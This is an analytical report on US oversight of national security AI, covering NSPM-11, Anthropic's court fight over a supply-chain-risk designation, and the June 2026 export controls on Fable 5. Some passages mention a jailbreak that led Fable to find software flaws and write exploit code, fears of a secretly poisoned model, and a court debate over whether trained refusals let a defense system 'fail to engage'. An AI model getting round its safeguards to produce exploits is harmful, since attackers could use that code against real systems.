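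Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office in May 2025 to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Presidents have also set limits on national security AI. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, ordered a companion document listing forbidden uses. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) named nine. President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, revokes NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

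The first seven rows of the table cover the nine forbidden uses, and the rest compare other provisions.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely because they exercise their rights | Banned | Partly kept, through a ban on unlawful surveillance |
| Unlawfully suppressing speech or the right to a lawyer; unlawful discrimination | Banned | Bans censorship of free speech; otherwise relies on a general duty to respect the Constitution and civil liberties |
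| Inferring emotions, or inferring traits such as religion or politics from biometrics alone | Banned, with an exception for some lawful uses of emotion detection | Dropped |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Allowed only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight | Specific rule dropped; general testing duty remains |
| Letting AI make final immigration decisions | Banned | Dropped |
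| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI | Banned without a sufficient warning to readers | Dropped |
| Removing humans from steps critical to the president's nuclear decisions | Banned | Dropped |
| Other "high-impact" uses | Required risk assessments, realistic tests, monitoring and, where practicable, independent review | Leaves the rules to a new governance policy, due in 90 days |
| Yearly inventories, privacy officials, whistleblower protection | Required | Not mentioned; the new policy could restore them |
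| International humanitarian and human rights law | Named explicitly | Not named; refers to "applicable laws" |
| Responsibility of commanders | Required a responsible human chain of command | Kept and given more prominence |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Also left to the directive, with an update and yearly reviews |
| Ideological bias | No equivalent ban | Added: agencies may not use AI to embed it |
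| Suppliers | No equivalent rule | Added: no company may be able to disable a system; agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies |

When a presidential ban ends, the agency doesn't necessarily gain permission to do what it prohibited. Several of the old bans covered only "unlawful" conduct, which remains unlawful. The Senate's version of the defense bill would also put a few limits into statute, including one on nuclear decisions. Neither president gave anyone a right to sue over a violation.

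The old rules would have restricted the city profiles less than their reputation suggests. They banned the project only if the agency singled people out solely for protected activity, such as attending a protest. But if the agency used the profiles to label residents as security threats, the rules would have presumed that use to be high-impact. The agency would then have had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system, and drop it if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks, though it could have sought a waiver. Under NSPM-11, the agency mainly has to conclude that the project is lawful.

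The new governance policy could narrow that difference. Under White House instructions, it should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, but only "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include their own safeguards for high-impact AI.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 invokes constitutional rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. EPIC also objects to a passage on the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution also protects noncitizens living in the country. That wording matters for the city profiles because a location file doesn't show anyone's citizenship.

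The administration says the memo preserves accountability by making commanders and agency heads answer for unlawful surveillance. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who served under Biden, gives this claim some support. He finds more continuity than change in the memo and says experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible for military AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, approves of combining faster adoption with testing, but he points out that the memo leaves open who decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to set the limits.

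Both readings are accurate about the text, since the memo removes most of the specific bans and keeps commanders responsible. But accountability within a chain of command works best against a subordinate who breaks the rules, and much less well when everyone in the chain wants the capability. As written, the old bans addressed that problem better, but they lasted less than twenty months because a president could end them with a signature.

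NSPM-11 also gives the buyers more control over testing. It requires the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, to write standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) had made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the main contact for developers' voluntary safety tests, although defense and intelligence agencies could run their own.

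### The condition of the outside checks

The surveillance court can refuse an application or demand changes to an agency's procedures, but it sees only part of what an agency does and usually hears only from the government. In the city example, it would have a role in searches of Section 702 messages and in new wiretaps, but not in the purchase or the profiles. It has no role in targeting. The public also can't yet judge the court's latest work on Section 702, because its March order was still unpublished in early December. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked in April for the order to be released within 15 days.

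Inspectors general have a wider view because they work inside agencies and can examine classified programs. They report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. But Trump fired about seventeen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, so their successors know the job is insecure. The defense secretary can also cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some intelligence and operational matters, but must tell Congress.

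The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, has produced some of the most detailed public accounts of Section 702. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member when it needs three for a quorum. A June 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire described the oversight bodies for Section 702 as "deliberately disabled". Even a full board would have no authority over a military strike in an ordinary war, and it could examine the city profiles only if they were part of a counterterrorism effort.

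Congress has the most power of these bodies because it can write binding rules and withhold money, but it doesn't always get the information it needs. Gallego had received no reply from Hegseth's office when NOTUS spoke to him a week after his letter, and Senator Warren complained in July about missing contract terms. GAO does better at getting information, since it got officials to admit problems with their own projects.

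Agencies cooperate more with Congress when they need something from it. Section 702 had an expiration date, so intelligence officials had to argue to Congress for its renewal, and the House turned them down. Agencies face no comparable requirement to return to Congress before they buy more location data or change their targeting doctrine.

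## Examine how the buyer treats a supplier that refuses

A private company that dislikes a supplier's terms can bargain, buy from someone else or do without. An agency that both oversees and buys AI can also use public powers against the supplier, for example by declaring it a danger to national security. If the agency only takes its business elsewhere, outsiders learn little except that it is a customer. If it uses a public power, it needs a public reason that fits what it did.

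The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case, because Anthropic sued and two federal courts examined the Pentagon's reasons.

### From negotiation to designation

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a sequence of events that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive hacking. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons that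 act without human control. On surveillance, the company said existing law was not written to address what AI made possible.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. During these talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a January memo requiring "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Both sides also made their case in public.

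On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

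Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

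The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts.

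### Which steps were open to any buyer

| Step | Could a private buyer take it? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand new terms and stop buying Claude | Yes | Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to do so |
| Keep contractors from using Claude in the buyer's own projects | Yes, through its contracts | In force for Pentagon work, under the surviving designation |
| Threaten to compel supply under the Defense Production Act | No | The Pentagon chose designation instead |
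| Order every other federal agency to stop using Claude | No | Lin blocked most of the agencies she had before her from carrying it out |
| Forbid contractors all business with Anthropic | No | Lin set it aside after the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Formally find that the supplier endangers national security | No | Lin set aside one designation; the appeals court in Washington upheld the other |

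The first two steps would have solved most of the Pentagon's practical problem. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, similarly observed that the Pentagon had passed over ordinary procurement channels for a rarely used statute. The Pentagon replied in court that ordinary channels would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This concern is reasonable, since much of the military's use of Claude came through companies such as Palantir, and canceling Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude in place there. But Michael hadn't mentioned the concern in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary rules appear to have ways of handling risky subcontractors.

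Lin's order relies partly on the same distinction between a customer and a government. Courts give officials more freedom to react to a contractor's speech when they use "contractual power", such as ending a contract, than when they use sovereign power over the public. Lin found that the Pentagon had used sovereign power, because its measures went far beyond its own contracts and officials seemed to want to deter other companies by making an example of Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test that gives officials more freedom.

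### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress used the same phrase, "supply chain risk", in both statutes but defined it differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defense legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
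| What the Pentagon can bar | The supplier's products in contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the Pentagon's work |
| Main safeguards | A written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | The same finding, plus notice and a chance to respond beforehand unless the need is urgent |
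| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court, in this case San Francisco | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Neither designation bars Anthropic from selling to civilian agencies or bars defense contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Those bans appeared only in the posts of February 27.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. The government then removed the label and allowed staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) reported Michael's complaint that her order would disrupt the military's ability to operate "with the partners it chooses". But the order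 did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products.

In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her account of the technical evidence is the most damaging part for the Pentagon. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see the military's prompts. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it.

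The government then changed its argument, telling the court that its "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference left was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Michael had based that distrust partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

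Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the restrictions had existed for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

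She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without notice, a chance to respond, or an urgent reason for haste. The § 3252 designation failed on separate grounds, because openly insisting on contract terms isn't covert sabotage by an adversary. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

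One of the procedural errors was itself a smaller conflict of interest. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain risks, but the Pentagon hadn't changed the rule. The Government Accountability Office objected to the same mix of roles in the military base cases. Michael has since become a vice chair of the task force that follows up on developers' safety promises.

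The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Her final order leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products by lawful means (National Law Review, 2026).

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

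In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

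The legal question was whether building in such restrictions counts as "manipulating" a product. The majority held that it does. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" and not just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the judges also said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

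The majority also rejected Anthropic's other objections, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic complained that the label had branded it a threat, but the judges pointed out that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. They held that a chance to object afterward satisfied due process because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. They rejected the free speech claim because they found that the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating even after Amodei published his criticisms.

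Anthropic's chance to object afterward was to ask the Pentagon itself to reconsider. It had the Pentagon's decision by June 4, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation evidently stayed in place. According to the company's later petition, the majority treated the procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That reasoning may be legally sound, but it is poor evidence that the Pentagon was open to persuasion.

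Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the argument in May. In her dissent she argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. Under a broader reading, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction would have to give in to the defense secretary or risk the label. She did not believe Congress had that situation in mind.

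Henderson's objection matters for judging a dual-role agency because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably make the same finding about any of them. It would still have to find that the designation was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points. In practice, the Pentagon has a lot of freedom to choose which suppliers' safeguards count as a threat. According to National Law Review's account of the ruling, the definition could also cover ordinary software companies that can push updates or cut off customers who haven't paid.

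### Where the two courts disagree

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about § 3252, because that statute concerns adversaries and so requires a bad motive, while § 4713 does not require one.

The two rulings do conflict over why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to a refusal to sign. Part of the difference may be that the courts reviewed different actions. Lin had to judge the posts of February 27, which attacked "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", as government actions in their own right. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the contract dispute explains much more easily.

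The courts also described the same incident differently. The D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a comment to a software vendor, and the record doesn't show what the concern was. Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic had no objection.

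Both cases may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The court had not decided on the petition when Morse wrote on November 20.

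The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit case ended. Her August judgment has probably made the appeal moot. The government had 60 days, until October 26, to appeal the judgment itself, and it is unclear whether it did.

### What outsiders told the courts

According to Anthropic's petition, outside parties filed 15 briefs in the D.C. Circuit. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only one supporting the government. Joel Thayer, who wrote that brief, accepts that national security can't end judicial review. But he argues that a company that gains from having its product built into military systems can't also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

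Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. Microsoft backed Anthropic in the San Francisco case. Anthropic had far more outside supporters than the government, but this is weak evidence about the law because the Justice Department was already arguing the government's side. The support does show that the concern extends well beyond Anthropic's usual allies.

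Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties urged the full court on October 20 to rehear the case, according to MeriTalk. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. They argued that a genuine risk finding starts with a specific threat and a comparison of alternatives, but that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it. They also thought that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of valuable capabilities, such as those of its Mythos model.

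### A real worry and a wish to punish

The Pentagon had a real reason to worry about reliability. Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, but it can train the next one to refuse more, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two limits. If that is accurate, no commander would want to depend on the arrangement.

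Two facts suggest the risk was smaller than the Pentagon claimed. The refusals that the government stressed in San Francisco came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the commercial version of Claude, not the military's version. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so it could have kept the model it had already tested while it found a replacement.

The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act did not necessarily contradict the designation. A customer could sensibly think that Claude was very valuable and that Anthropic's control over it was a risk, and so want either to take over that control or to remove the product. Lin thought the two were contradictory because Anthropic could not be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The threat is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a company forced to supply its model would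 have more reason to sabotage it. Hegseth's ultimatum is also hard to reconcile with that fear, because signing the contract would have eased a worry about refusals but not one about sabotage.

A wish to punish the supplier best explains the measures that concerns about Claude's reliability can't justify. If Claude might fail in a weapons system, the Pentagon should remove it from weapons systems. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, had no such reason to drop it, and a defense contractor's private use of Claude doesn't endanger a military operation. The government's lawyers suggested Hegseth could not have meant his ban on all commercial activity literally, because he had no power to impose it. But he never withdrew it, and at the March hearing the lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it.

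The two motives can easily coexist, which partly explains why the courts reached different conclusions. Even if the full D.C. Circuit leaves its panel's ruling in place, it will have approved only the exclusion from Pentagon work. No court has accepted the wider measures, which are the best evidence that senior officials will use public powers against a supplier that refuses what the Pentagon wants.

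However, this may not be evidence about the NSA, because Trump and Hegseth made the decisions and the NSA went on using Mythos. The motive also seems to have been partly political. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and he might have attacked it even if the military had never wanted its model. The dispute was also over the Pentagon's own use of Claude, so it isn't direct evidence of how a buyer would treat a model's public release. A different department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which need separate examination.

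### Whether other developers changed their terms

The former officials warned that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", but there is no documented case of another developer dropping a safeguard because of what happened to Anthropic.

The government's measures affected Anthropic's customers. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade groups told Lin's court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment. A designation can therefore hurt a developer through its customers, which gives other developers a reason to avoid being designated, though these reactions aren't evidence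 that any developer has changed its own terms.

OpenAI's behavior is mixed evidence on whether the threat against Anthropic intimidated other suppliers. OpenAI signed its deal on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic, which could look like a response to the threat, but it tightened the surveillance wording three days later. Suppliers also objected successfully to the civilian version of the "any lawful use" clause, which suggests that the industry was not too frightened to object.

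Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors warier of publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Outsiders would then learn less about these disputes, because much of what they know about the limits Anthropic wanted comes from the company arguing in public and then suing.

Better evidence will be hard to get. Hegseth's January memo applied to every developer, so one that gave up its limits afterward might just have wanted the business. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. If so, they may have had little to give up. The final contract also won't show whether a developer decided not to propose a safeguard. Earlier drafts would show what each company had asked for before and after February 27, but the Pentagon has released few of them.

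## Test release decisions for signs of the buyer's interest

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned the military's own use of Claude. Decisions about releasing a model affect everyone else, and a buyer's motive is harder to recognize in them. Officials will say they are protecting national security whether they really are or whether they want to punish a supplier or keep a good hacking tool scarce. Four signs can help an outsider tell these motives apart. All four can also have innocent causes, so it helps to decide in advance what a decision made purely for security would look like.

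| Sign | What to expect if security were the only motive |
|---|---|
| Officials treat similar models differently depending on the supplier | Models with the same abilities and equally strong safeguards face the same limits, and officials can trace any difference to a test result |
| Officials exempt the government's own use | Agencies get access because they need the model for defense and can protect it, on the same conditions as a hospital or power company |
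| A restriction follows a contract dispute | The date follows a discovery about the model, or its release, whatever the state of contract talks |
| Officials withhold their reasons | They keep details of an attack secret, but they tell the developer what to fix, brief Congress, and explain themselves publicly after the fix |

The two cases that best fit the test come from June 2026, before the government had finished its secret framework for pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409.

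### The export controls of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, including automated filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

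The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

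Both grounds were weak. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or trained parameters, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau concluded that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them a copy, was not an export. And a regulation about a few hostile countries is an odd basis for requiring a license for every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

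The letter did not explain what was wrong with the models. Anthropic came to understand that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also raised them with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that report when a House member asked him in July. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also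 builds competing models.

People disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

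That comparison doesn't fully answer the government's worry. Fable's safeguards block access to Mythos-level abilities that Haiku 4.5 lacks. An official could reasonably worry more about what the next person might get out of Fable than about what the Amazon researchers got. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and that no developer can make a model completely resistant to narrower ones. It argued that no frontier model could go on sale under the government's apparent standard.

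### The terms of return

The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the market the next day.

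In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI, Commerce's testing center, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why Fable had to be made unavailable to everyone while Anthropic improved them. But the only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

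Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, a large amount of computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside the evaluators. These promises are useful to an overseer but would also be useful to a customer, though Anthropic described some of them as a continuation of work it was already doing.

### The GPT-5.6 rollout

While Fable was offline, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. The US government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had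 tested and approved the model.

OpenAI complied on June 26 and told customers in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the preview was limited at the government's request. Around 20 companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI publicly objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

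CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts were in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general release followed on July 9. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He didn't describe the changes, so it is unclear whether they affected the model, its safeguards or only the rollout.

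A White House official disputed that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, because developers decide when and how widely to release their models.

### Applying the four signs

**Different treatment by supplier.** Commerce gave Anthropic a binding order, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply, and the company's main product was unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI received a request, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview. This apparently large gap may partly reflect timing, because Fable was already on sale when the concern was raised and GPT-5.6 wasn't. It is easier to delay a launch than to vet the customers of a model that is already public.

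The two companies' willingness to cooperate may also explain some of the difference, although accounts of it conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions, if any" Commerce was drawing between models. To answer them, Commerce would need results for both companies' models on the same tests, and it has published none.

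**Exemptions for the government.** The June 12 order applied to foreign nationals, so an American agency with American staff could have kept using both models. Agencies lost access because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. When the models began to return, approved institutions, including government agencies, got Mythos before the public got Fable back. An official concerned only with security might choose the same sequence, because a hundred institutions are easier to vet than hundreds of millions of users. It would be much more suspicious if agencies had received Mythos for offensive hacking while companies could use it only for defense. The reporting on the June 26 letter doesn't establish whether that happened.

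The timing fits a security scare more closely than it fits the contract dispute. Commerce acted three days after the release and, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a day after Jassy's reported call, while the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk more than three months earlier. The lawsuits were still going on, though, so a restriction on almost any date in 2026 would have followed something in that dispute. Duncan also describes an earlier scare, when officials considered export controls after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company, but held off once Anthropic withdrew the access. Officials looking for a pretext to hurt Anthropic would have had less reason to hold off.

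OpenAI was in no known dispute with the Pentagon when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

**Withheld reasons** are the clearest of the four signs. Anthropic says that on June 12 it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the order ever appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Anthropic had blocked the technique by June 30, which removed the best reason for secrecy, but Commerce still didn't publish its assessment.

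But the administration also keeps such letters private when it has no feud with the company. In April 2025 it used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of a chip to China, and the public learned of it only because Nvidia had to tell its investors. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the bureau uses these letters increasingly often. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was the target, though it is still a reason to distrust the process.

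### Security, a feud or improvisation

Kessler and Lutnick say the motive was security, and some outsiders find this at least plausible. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants Congress to rein in the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

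Others suspect that the feud with Anthropic played a part. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* compares the controls to other cases in which Trump used arbitrary regulatory power to punish enemies. It also describes a rival camp that blames Anthropic for complaining about regulation after years of asking for it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is more cautious, saying that the bad relationship made it hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

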